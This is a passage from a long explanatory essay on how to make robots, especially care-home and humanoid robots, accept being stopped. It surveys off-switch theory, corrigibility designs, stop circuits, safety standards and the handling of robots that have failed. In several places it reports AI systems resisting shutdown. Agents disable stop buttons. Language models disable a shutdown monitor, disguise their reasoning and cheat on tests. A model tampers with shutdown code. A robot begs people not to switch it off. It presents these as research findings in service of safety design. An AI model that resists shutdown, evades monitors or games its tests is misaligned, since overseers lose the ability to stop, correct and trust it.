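$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

$\Pr(C)$ is the chance that the person will overrule the robot's best guess, and $E[\pi']$ measures how strongly her approval depends on $U$. More doubt about $U$ increases $\Pr(C)$. If her answers don't depend on $U$, $E[\pi']$ is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's decision as a message about her preferences. In that model too, a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about what an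 irrational person wants.

The result is reassuring only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. A robot defers least when its error is systematic, which is also when people most need to stop it. For example, a robot whose software has no measure of privacy may have gone through ten thousand bedroom doors without a collision. It may then estimate a 99 per cent probability that going in is fine, and it will treat a resident's shout as her mistake.

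A robot that weighs people's reliability may also ignore someone it should obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. That is sensible, but the same reasoning would lead a care-home robot to discount a resident with dementia who told it to leave her room. The home's rules require the robot to stop for anybody, so whether it stops can't depend on its estimate of how often that person is right.

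A robot that doubted everything would be easy to stop but almost useless. A delivery robot, for example, would ask for approval of every movement. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and excess doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about $U$. With other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. Garber and colleagues later found that giving the person more information can weaken the robot's incentive to wait, because waiting itself conveys information. Hudson raises the more basic objection that the argument works only for a robot already trying to do what is best for the person, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure this.

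In 2023 Carey and Everitt set out what else is needed for an off switch to protect people. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their three conditions:

- Obedience: the robot shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- Vigilance: the person tells it to shut down whenever, as far as she knows, stopping would be better than continuing.
- Caution: shutting down immediately does no harm on average.

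If obedience, vigilance and caution all hold, people will on average be no worse off for having the robot. But vigilance fails when one nurse covers three floors at night, and caution fails when a robot is holding a patient in the air. Obedience isn't enough by itself. Nayebi proves that a robot can do good on balance without being correctable, or be fully correctable and still do more harm than good. For example, a robot might halt on every request but spill soup whenever nobody is watching.

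### Cancelling what a stop costs

Another approach leaves the robot's goal unchanged but gives it rewards that make up for whatever it loses when people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong describe an earlier proposal by Armstrong for these "compensatory rewards". Soares and colleagues used the idea to make a large class of agents indifferent to a later change in their goals.

In the patrol example, a finished patrol scored 10, a halted one scored 0, the chance of a press was 0.3 and disabling the button deducted 1 point. Suppose the software also awards $k$ points whenever somebody presses the button. Leaving the button alone then gives an expected score of $7 + 0.3k$, while disabling it still gives 9. The robot will leave the button alone if $k$ is above about 6.7. But if $k$ is above 10, a halted patrol scores more than a finished one, and the robot has a reason to press its own button.

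With compensation of exactly 10 points, the robot has no reason to prevent or cause a button press. Keeping the compensation at the right level is difficult because the patrol's expected score changes as the robot moves round the building. An indifferent robot also has no reason to fix a loose cable behind the button, since it scores the same whether or not the button works. Nayebi adds that neither compensation nor safe interruptibility ensures that a robot is honest or that any agents it creates will also accept being stopped.

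### Comparing only histories of equal length

Indifference is fragile because any small advantage to one option ends it. Somebody indifferent between tea and coffee will take the coffee if it comes with a biscuit. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts this with a preferential gap, in which an agent prefers neither of two options and a small improvement to one may not change that. For example, somebody torn between nursing and teaching will probably still be torn if the teaching job pays £10 a year more.

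Thornley proved three theorems that gave him reason to look for an alternative to ordinary preferences. The first links a preference about the button to attempts to control it. The second suggests that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third shows that a more patient agent will give up more now to influence the button later. Designers therefore have to build agents that violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, but on a first look, none was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate.

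He later proposed that an agent should prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Suppose the patrol robot can either leave its button alone or give up a point to disable it. Among patrols that end early, the robot prefers the one where it keeps the point, and the same is true among patrols that run to the end. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the button. Disabling it would make a long patrol more likely, but the robot doesn't count that as a benefit because it doesn't prefer long patrols to short ones. Clark acknowledges that his own argument for resistance doesn't apply to such an agent, because that argument assumes an agent can rank all outcomes.

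Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agents collected coins and could make the game last longer by stepping on a button. The training rewarded them for two things. One was neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths $l$ of the game:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

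The agents were scored on neutrality and usefulness. When a game has two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a game of the length it chose. The agents learned to score close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and collects 10. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages 5.5, but still gets the maximum score because it takes every coin available at each length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Thorstad compares such an agent to somebody who refuses to pay taxes because he would rather have the money whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring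 that paying affects whether he goes to jail. The agent similarly ignores that it can choose how long it keeps working.

Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax" and argues that nobody can say whether it is worth accepting without knowing how common resistance is. In a care home, the method might make a robot indifferent between recharging in time for supper and running flat after lunch, if running flat counted as the end of its history. Designers could perhaps reduce the loss by counting only stops that people request. Hudson objects that the method treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

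### Scoring a stop as if the robot had refused it

Hudson's design, the corrigibility transformation, converts almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept being stopped. He shows why it is needed with a gridworld where an agent must cross a square that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. If designers penalise the agent for refusing requests, it detours to press the button first, and if they reward it for accepting them, it goes out of its way to trigger them.

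The transformation has two steps. The designer first gives the robot a free way to refuse a stop, so that spending anything on disabling the button is a waste. The designer then scores every action as the original goal would if the robot refused all stops, whether or not it actually refuses them, and adds a small bonus for accepting. With the numbers from the patrol example and a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

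| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol and refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Patrol and accept stops | 7 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button and refuse stops | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept stops | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed goal changes the robot's best choice from refusing to stop to patrolling normally and stopping when asked. The robot now receives its score when it chooses an action, before carrying it out. Later scores don't count, so it gains nothing by staying switched on or by tampering with its scoring afterwards.

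Hudson proves that the transformed goal doesn't reduce the robot's performance until somebody requests a change, and that no goal under which the robot accepts changes can do better. The transformed goal also gives the robot no reason to resist being stopped halfway through an action. The proof covers goals that place no value on the robot keeping its present goal. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the robot has. An extended version penalises the robot for creating agents that won't accept changes, but somebody has to specify in advance which actions would create them.

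The transformed goal still doesn't discourage the robot from preventing stops when doing so has no downside for it, so engineers have to make sure that tampering always has at least a slight downside. The goal also protects only approved channels for stopping the robot. In one of Hudson's tests, the intended behaviour included disabling a shutdown signal that came through an unapproved channel. In the care home, the stop button and a spoken "stop" would presumably be approved, but a resident who wedged a chair under her door handle would be using neither, so the transformed goal would give the robot no reason to leave the chair alone.

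In that test, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second gridworld, an agent picked fruit and could receive an instruction to pick only ripe fruit from then on. Large rewards for accepting the instruction worked about as well as the transformation, but agents trained with them often passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for places where they could get the instruction.

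Hudson also tried describing the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they were told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. The models almost always left the monitor working, as intended, but still cheated about 92 per cent of the time.

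### Ranking obedience above the task

Compensation and the corrigibility transformation both keep a single reward function. Nayebi proves that, for an agent that adds up its future rewards, no single reward function can meet all the conditions for corrigibility across a class of problems with three features. The agent can switch itself off and earn 0 from then on. It can rewire its own scoring to give itself a constant reward more than twice as high as anything the task offers. And some situations that people consider catastrophic still earn it positive reward. Such an agent scores more by rewiring itself than by doing its job, and more in a catastrophe than switched off.

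This doesn't contradict Hudson's result, because an agent with his transformed goal doesn't add up future rewards. It also doesn't apply directly to a robot that can't reach its own scoring software. But the care-home robot's original scoring shared one of the features, since barging in on a resident earned points and being switched off earned none.

Nayebi's solution is to score five objectives separately and give the higher ones so much weight that the lower ones can't outweigh them. With invented weights, and a task worth between −10 and 10, the ranking might look like this:

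| Objective | Weight | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an action and wait for a person's reply | 73 | −1 or 1 |
| Keep the off switch working and within reach | 43 | −1 to 0 |
| Say only what is true | 42 | −1 or 1 |
| Avoid effects that close off other options | 41 | −1 to 0 |
| Do the task | 1 | −10 to 10 |

If the robot acts without waiting, its top score changes from 1 to −1 and it loses 146 points. It could gain at most 145 points in return: 84 for truthfulness, 41 for avoiding side effects and 20 for the task. It can't gain anything on the off switch, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. The robot therefore always waits, however valuable the task is.

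Nayebi's guarantee extends to tasks with many steps and to robots that create other agents. It also allows for errors when software learns the five scores from data, and it limits how often the robot can break a safety condition. For a single decision, that limit depends on the largest error in the total score over everything that could happen. A neural network's largest errors may well come in situations that nobody thought to test. In the example, the margin is one point, so an error slightly larger than that could make the robot act without waiting. Designers would want much wider gaps between the weights.

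The top objective is also impractical as it stands, because it rewards the robot for waiting for a reply before it acts. With 40 residents and three visits each, someone would have to approve 120 deliveries a day. The home could treat a few seconds of silence as approval, but then a resident who is asleep or can't speak would be counted as approving every visit to her room.

### What could go into a robot in 2026

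Many robots in 2026 run a large neural network trained mainly on recordings. The network doesn't explicitly compare the scores for leaving a stop button alone and disabling it, so engineers would have to build most of these designs into its training.

Orseau and Armstrong's way of recording a stop is the simplest of these designs to adopt. In RECAP, Physical Intelligence's training method, people label a robot's attempts. If they counted every stopped trip as a failure, the robot could learn to avoid the nurses' station, much as a robot using Sarsa would. They could instead give a stopped trip the value that RECAP's value function predicted just before the stop, unless the carer had marked the stop as criticism. This should remove much of the bias, although no proof covers such a network.

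A value function of this kind might also supply the prediction that Hudson's transformation needs. He suggests adding a critic, a second output of the network that estimates how well each action would turn out if the robot refused to stop. The critic has to learn this from some attempts in which the robot carries on after a request to stop, so those attempts should be run in a simulator. Hudson argues that the training should help even if the network isn't pursuing a goal in any strict sense, because it never rewards the network for making an effort to avoid a stop. Suppliers could put the transformed goal in a language model's prompt much sooner, but models have often disobeyed written instructions to allow shutdown.

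It is harder to make a robot defer to people because it is uncertain about what they want. A robot using ThriftyDAgger requests help based on how unfamiliar or risky a scene seems, not on how uncertain it is about the resident's wishes. Engineers would need a reliable estimate of the network's uncertainty about people's wishes, and they would have to keep that estimate from overriding a resident's request to stop.

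A separate stop circuit already provides part of the ranking, because it overrides the network whatever the network's scores are. It ensures that the robot stops when someone presses the button, provided the robot can't reach the circuit or keep people away from it. The circuit can't make the robot truthful or prevent it from choosing routes that avoid the staff.

The evidence for these designs comes mostly from proofs and simulations. Orseau and Armstrong used mathematics, as did Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Hudson and Cullen's team both worked with gridworlds and language models. Palisade used a physical robot dog but didn't test any of these designs.

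A supplier could test whether real robots learn to avoid places where people stop them, without much equipment. Staff would stop a properly working robot on half its trips past a marked spot and restart it a minute later. They would leave an identical robot alone. Both robots would keep learning for a month. If only the first began to avoid the spot, the stops would be the likely cause.

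## Stopping a moving machine safely

Even a robot carefully trained to accept being stopped may fail to stop in a situation that nobody tested. The separate safety circuit must therefore provide a stop path, a chain of simple parts from the button to the motors. This path must halt the robot even if the network has crashed or rates continuing above stopping.

### From the button to the motors

In a typical design, the red stop button holds two pairs of electrical contacts closed, and a small safety controller checks that current is flowing through both. Pressing the button opens the contacts and interrupts the current, which stops the robot. A cut or loose wire also interrupts the current, so most wiring faults stop the robot instead of leaving it running with a stop button that doesn't work. The robot then won't move until somebody repairs the fault.

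The safety controller then stops sending a signal to the motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. Without that signal, the motors can't produce turning force. The electric current that held the brakes open also stops, so springs clamp them shut. Releasing the button doesn't restart the robot, because somebody has to reset it first.

The neural network can keep sending commands, but the drives can't act on them. Engineers can test this part of the circuit completely, because two pairs of contacts have only four combinations of open and closed. The robot must stop unless both pairs are closed.

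Separation also protects the stop from the robot's own software, such as the language model that tampered with the shutdown code in Palisade's robot-dog test. In 2026, more than 100 contributors to an international statement on AI safety research, drawn up around a meeting in Singapore, adopted the same principle for AI agents in general. They said people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does, using mechanisms outside its reasoning that it can't tamper with. A robot can meet most of these requirements, but it often can't reverse what it has done, such as spilling soup on somebody.

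Some suppliers are moving the two parts closer together. NVIDIA presents its Halos system for robots as a single platform for AI computing and safety, because it considers traditional methods inadequate for robots that work outside cages. Sharing a platform doesn't necessarily let the network interfere with the stop, but the supplier has to show that no fault or command on the AI side can block it. A robot can also use the more sophisticated layer to decide when to slow down and a simple circuit to respond to the stop button.

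### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A maker chooses among them based on a risk assessment and what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

| Category | Power to the motors | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
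| 0 | Cut at once | A drive develops a fault and the wheels speed up |
| 1 | Kept on while the robot brakes, then cut | A carer presses the red button as the robot nears a resident |
| 2 | Kept on during braking and afterwards | The robot waits outside a door, holding up a tray |

A category 1 stop is usually more orderly than a category 0 stop. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's robot arms stay on their programmed path during a category 1 stop, whereas in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave the path. But a category 1 stop requires working drives and controls, so the company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety controls develop a fault.

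According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, categories 0 and 1 may be used for emergency shutdown, but category 2 may not. Category 2 is unsuitable because a motor that still has power can start moving again. Motor drives have matching functions built in. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* equates category 0 with "safe torque off", the removal of turning force described above, and category 1 with a function called SS1-t.

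Stopping harder isn't always safer. A robot moving at speed $v$ whose circuit takes time $t$ to react, and which then slows at a steady rate $a$, travels a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the care-home robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and its circuit reacts in 0.1 seconds. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it stops in $0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48$ metres. While it slows, the surface of the soup tilts by about 11 degrees. In a bowl 16 centimetres wide, the soup rises about 1.6 centimetres at the front edge, not counting any sloshing. Braking at 0.5 m/s² reduces the rise to about 0.4 centimetres but lengthens the stop to 1.56 metres. A robot could brake gently for a resident at the far end of the corridor and hard for one who steps out in front of it.

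A robot without power can still hurt someone. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, warns that hazardous energy can remain in capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders. An arm can sag under its own weight unless a brake holds it, but if the arm has stopped against a resident's chest, the brake keeps her pinned. Staff therefore need a way to move the arm by hand when the motors have no power.

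### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The stop categories describe what happens to the power. Other standards distinguish stops by who or what triggers them and why.

A person triggers an emergency stop because something is going wrong. In the care home, a carer presses the red button because the arm is pushing a resident's chair over. ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how emergency stop devices must work, as Schneider Electric notes.

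A sensor or guard triggers a protective stop, so nobody has to notice the danger. According to the OPC Foundation, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, required at least one protective stop that external safety devices could connect to. For example, a laser scanner could halt the care-home robot when a foot comes within half a metre of its wheels.

The current edition of the standard (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. The normal stop is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift, and must not drop the load by accident. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that it is also meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If staff use the emergency stop to park a robot every evening, people can no longer take its use as a sign that something is wrong. European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw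 national standards that conflict with the new edition, according to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025).

An early death shows why a robot needs protective stops as well as emergency stops. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts that in January 1979 a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed Robert Williams from behind while he was fetching parts at a Ford factory in Michigan. Nobody found him for half an hour. An emergency button wouldn't have helped, because he didn't see the machine coming and evidently nobody was watching, but a sensor that triggered a protective stop might have.

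In 1981, Kenji Urada jumped over the safety fence round a robot in a Japanese factory to repair it, and the arm crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know this and couldn't help until somebody switched the robot off. A care home that relies on agency staff at night could easily have nobody on duty who knows how to stop its robot.

ISO 10218-1 doesn't cover the care-home robot because it excludes service robots that the public can reach. The relevant standard is ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use. Its second edition, which will replace the 2014 version, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026.

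### Robots that fall when the power goes

All three stop categories work well for a four-wheeled robot, which stays upright when its motors are off. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only while its software keeps correcting its balance. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal (republished in Mint) that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

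When a humanoid robot topples after an emergency stop, the person who pressed the stop button is the one most likely to be within reach of the fall. If the centre of mass of a 90-kilogram humanoid drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about $90 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 700$ joules, about the same energy as a 35-kilogram sack dropped from two metres.

A category 0 stop is therefore dangerous for a humanoid near people. A category 2 stop leaves it standing, but only while its balance software works. The most promising choice is a category 1 stop in which the robot sits or kneels before cutting its power. But the robot still has to balance for another second or two, using legs and sensors whose failure may have caused the stop. Engineers can keep the learned controller out of this movement by giving the stop path a small, fixed crouching program, but the stop will still be more complex than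 a button and a brake. A humanoid also needs a plan for falling in case the crouch fails.

Robot makers approach safe stopping differently. Neura Robotics builds a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (about 80 kg). According to the same report in Mint, its founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. Dexmate's robots have a wheeled base instead of legs, and the base holds the battery and electronics to keep the centre of mass low. Agility's robots work in a cage. Fort Robotics supplies controllers that combine information from several sources, which can include sensors around the workspace, so that a robot can respond to where people are.

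Dexmate's solution seems by far the best for a care home, where the robot doesn't need legs to deliver lunch. Reger's controlled collapse reduces the area where someone could get hurt, but it doesn't protect a resident who is holding the robot's arm.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, which presents a supplier's view, argues that humanoids should slow down, change route or pause in proportion to the danger instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This would reduce falls. But it doesn't settle what the robot should do when a person presses the emergency stop button or a motor fails, since the robot can't simply choose a different route in those cases.

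In the mishaps on record from 2026, one humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant and another kicked a child. Neither is known to have lost power, so they don't test any of these designs. But the restaurant case shows why stopping a robot safely is difficult, because staff would want to stop a flailing machine at once, yet it could fall on the diners if the button simply cut its power.

### A standard for machines that balance

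No ISO standard covered balancing robots in factories when work on a new one began. ISO explained in its proposal that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots can have any number of legs, wheels or arms. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that experts found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so they defined the group by what happens when the power fails.

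Franklin said that the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, and that the standard should be published around May 2028. By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft for consultation. A wider round of comments and voting comes next, followed by final approval, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company in the working group. The group wants to specify safe outcomes and let makers choose how to reach them. This suits a field where one firm's robot crouches and another's collapses, but it makes the test methods more important, since each maker will have to show that its method works. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe started in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

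Publication in 2028 won't resolve the question for care homes, because the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots that people ride or wear. A second part, on integrating these robots into particular applications, hasn't followed yet. Researchers aren't filling the gap quickly either. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls, and fewer with standards.

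### Stopping a robot from a distance

Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, which reports the view of the manufacturer IDEC, points out that people can't always reach a stop button on a robot or approach the robot while it is moving. A remote stop would let a carer halt it from the other end of the corridor, but restarting it remotely is dangerous because someone may be in a blind spot. IDEC therefore requires somebody to reset the machine manually before it runs again. In the care home, anyone with a handset could stop the robot, but only a person who can see all round it should be able to restart it.

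Radio links also fail. A robot that waited for a "stop" message would keep going if the link was down, so engineers usually have the handset or base station send a short "carry on" message many times a second. The robot stops when these messages stop arriving, just as it does when current stops flowing through the button's contacts.

The designer must decide how many missed messages in a row the robot should tolerate before stopping. Suppose the station sends ten messages a second and one in a hundred is lost at random. With 864,000 messages a day, stopping after two losses in a row would produce about 86 false stops daily, and stopping after three would produce about one. Waiting for a fourth would cut this to about one every four months, and the robot would travel only another 12 centimetres at 1.2 metres per second before reacting.

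Real losses come in clusters, for example whenever the robot enters a lift. No setting of the counter helps there, because a robot that halts in the lift doorway blocks the lift. The home could instead let the robot finish the ride at low speed using its own sensors, then park at a marked spot outside. The stop button on the robot's body must keep working throughout, so a remote stop can supplement it but shouldn't replace it.

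### Planned exits

Many tasks, such as riding a lift, have moments when a robot can't safely stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions aren't atomic, meaning that they can be left partly done, and that stopping halfway can itself be dangerous. Engineers should therefore define approved exit states, the conditions in which the robot is allowed to end up when it loses permission to continue.

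Losing permission differs from a fault or a hazard because an action can be safe but unauthorised. If the manager bars the care-home robot from the top floor while it is up there with a full tray, there is no danger, so it can drive to the lift and leave. But if a carer sees its arm pressing on a resident, the robot must stop at once. The robot can't distinguish these cases from a single "stop" signal, so they need separate channels.

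Carrying a person is the hardest case. Suppose a robot with two arms moves a patient from her bed to a chair. For each phase, its designers have to ask what is supporting her, where she could safely stay if the power then failed, and how long it would take to get her there. With invented time limits, the plan might look like this:

| Phase | Exit when someone says "stop" | Time limit | Exit if a motor fails |
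|---|---|---|---|
| Arms approach the patient | Halt | 1 second | Cut power |
| Arms under her, bed still taking her weight | Halt, then withdraw when the carer agrees | 1 second to halt | Cut power; the carer slides the arms out |
| Patient just above the bed | Lower her onto the bed | 5 seconds | Brakes hold; the carer lowers her with a hand crank |
| Between bed and chair | Lower her onto whichever is nearer | 15 seconds | Brakes hold; staff bring a hoist |
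| Patient just above the chair | Lower her into the chair | 5 seconds | Brakes hold; the carer lowers her with a hand crank |
| Patient seated, arms withdrawing | Halt | 1 second | Cut power |

The right-hand column requires brakes that hold the patient's full weight without electricity, arms with a crank, and a hoist within reach in the home. If the home has no hoist, the robot shouldn't start the transfer. The limits also rule out stalling. For example, when the patient is just above the bed, the robot has five seconds and may only lower her.

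Industrial engineers may already have part of such a plan. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML and ISA-88, two schemes for describing the states and steps of automated production, but advises checking whether they cover every exit. Few robot standards help with carrying people. ISO 10218-1 excludes lifting or transporting people (ISO, 2025), and CEN's *prEN ISO 13482* (2024), a draft of the new service-robot standard, sets no requirements for transporting them.

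To test a plan, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the machine's response with the approved exit. Suppose the robot would respond wrongly during 2 per cent of the transfer, perhaps as the patient's weight passes from the bed to the arms. A hundred random stops, with a dummy in place of the patient, would miss the fault about 13 per cent of the time ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$), and 150 would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. Testers would probably find it sooner by adding stops at the changes between phases. The supplier should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved each exit.

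### When people hesitate to press

Even a perfect stop path depends on somebody pressing the button, and people can be reluctant to switch off a robot that seems to have a mind. In an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues (2007), *"Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!"*, participants played a game with iCat, a robot with a cat-like face. The robot played either intelligently or unintelligently, and its manner was either agreeable or disagreeable. When told to switch it off, participants hesitated about three times as long over the intelligent, agreeable robot as over the unintelligent, disagreeable one.

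Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, tested how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. They analysed data from 85 people who had each spent time with Nao, a small humanoid robot that behaved either sociably or like a machine. Each person could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot begged about half of them not to. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on.

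That is 30 per cent, though with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 45 per cent. People were free to leave the robot on, and nothing bad happened if they did, so a carer who sees a robot's arm on somebody's chest would surely hesitate less. But many stops are less clear-cut, and a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels six metres if a carer hesitates for five seconds.

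People hesitated longest when the Nao had first seemed machine-like and then pleaded with them. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with their earlier impression of the robot. Designers therefore can't safely assume that people would dismiss a plea from a plain delivery robot.

These results support limiting what a robot says when someone stops it to practical warnings, such as "Patient in my arms, lowering her now". It shouldn't promise to do better or even ask whether the person is sure. The iCat experiment suggests this isn't quite enough, because the robot's manner beforehand also affected how long people hesitated. A robot that chats warmly with residents for months may be hard for them to switch off even if it says nothing at the time.

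Regulators have started to consider such attachment. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, which would forbid them to encourage emotional dependence and would let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026). In the meantime, a care home can take the simpler step of having every carer, including agency staff, stop the robot with the red button at the start of their first shift, so that they know where the button is and how the robot responds before they need to use it in an emergency.

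## Restricting, retraining and withdrawing a robot that has failed

After a carer ends a bad visit by pressing the red button, somebody still has to decide whether the robot goes out again the next morning. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, compared such decisions with the ways people censure each other, from mild disapproval through isolation to execution. They proposed that people could respond to an artificial agent in matching ways, by monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software already does much the same when it offers to repair, quarantine or delete an infected file.

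Floridi and Sanders wanted people to act on the agent directly because the search for a human culprit often fails. Large teams write software, managers change the plans, and some components come from other companies. In their view, re-engineering an agent is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks after a flood. They judged an agent against a threshold that people set on observable quantities. In the care home, the quantity might be unannounced entries per thousand visits.

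*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to their paper, argues that an agent controlled by a table of rules it can't modify isn't a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. Many robots fit this description because their suppliers fix the network's weights between updates. Censuring such a robot is therefore not enough, because its supplier also has to answer for what it does.

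The steps also need adjusting for a machine with a body. A delivery robot that loses its network connection can still drive down a corridor, and staff may no longer be able to stop it remotely, so isolating it means locking it in a storeroom. If its software is deleted after a serious incident, the supplier should keep a sealed copy that no working robot can load, because investigators may need to run the same software to find out what went wrong.

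### What condemnation adds to repair

Cogley's article in The Gradient defends disabling or destroying a military robot in a way that expresses condemnation of what it did. He calls this "punishment*", adding the asterisk because the robots he imagines feel no pain.

Cogley's reasons for punishing robots are the usual ones for punishing humans, which are that it deters, restores trust, communicates condemnation and teaches others not to do the same. Deterrence and teaching add little for the care-home robot. Cogley proposes building robots that learn from seeing other robots punished, but the supplier can directly send every robot a correction that specifies the fault. A robot that watched the staff dismantle another robot would have to infer which behaviour was being punished.

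Trust and condemnation are different, because they concern people. If the supplier quietly updates the robot overnight, the resident whose room it entered doesn't know whether anybody took her complaint seriously. Cogley argues similarly that punishing* a robot for a war crime would show the enemy that their lives count. But a supplier could easily condemn the robot by scrapping it in front of the residents, then deliver a new one with the same software the next day. The resident would learn more from a manager who told her what the robot did wrong, what had changed and who would answer for it if it happened again. Condemnation is therefore worth adding to repair, but it works better when the responsible people express it to her directly than when they punish the robot.

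### From narrower tasks to retirement

A care home needs more steps than Floridi and Sanders listed, since most faults call for something between a repair and a deletion. Its plan might look like this:

| Step | What happens | Trigger | Evidence needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the tasks | The robot leaves trays outside bedrooms | One confirmed unannounced entry | The cause, and a clean run of tests at doors |
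| Roll back the software | The supplier restores the previous version | A fault that began with an update | The new version handles the recorded incident correctly |
| Retrain | The supplier trains the robot on corrected visits | A fault present in every stored version | Tests of the correction and of older skills |
| Suspend | Staff lock the robot away | An injury, a failed stop, or a fault that returns after retraining | A cause confirmed by somebody outside the supplier, then a return in stages |
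| Retire | The home sends the robot back | No known cause, no affordable repair, or residents who don't want it | None; any replacement has to qualify from the beginning |

The home doesn't have to go through these steps in order. If the arm presses on somebody's chest, the staff should suspend the robot at once, but ten complaints about cold tea shouldn't lead to suspension.

Narrowing the tasks is usually the best start, because it takes minutes and the robot can keep delivering lunch. It works only if the designers made the robot's permissions separable. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, describes a failure of this kind in software. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.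 Similarly, if a care-home robot's software couldn't distinguish one floor from another, the manager couldn't bar it from one floor without withdrawing it from all of them.

Rolling back is quick too, but it often leaves the fault in place. The care-home robot has barged in since the day it arrived, because of how the supplier scored deliveries, so every earlier version would too. A rollback also discards whatever the robot has learned since that version. For example, it might go back to knocking for the deaf resident, who can't hear a knock and needs a flashing light. Retraining can remove an old fault, but it may damage other skills, so the table includes tests for both.

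The plan should also name who takes each step. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although all were allowed to. He died ten days later. In the care home, any carer should be able to suspend the robot, but one named person on each shift should have the duty to do so. The manager should have to sign before the robot returns to service, because returning it by mistake could harm a resident, which is much worse than the staff time lost to a mistaken suspension.

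### What a robot should show before it returns

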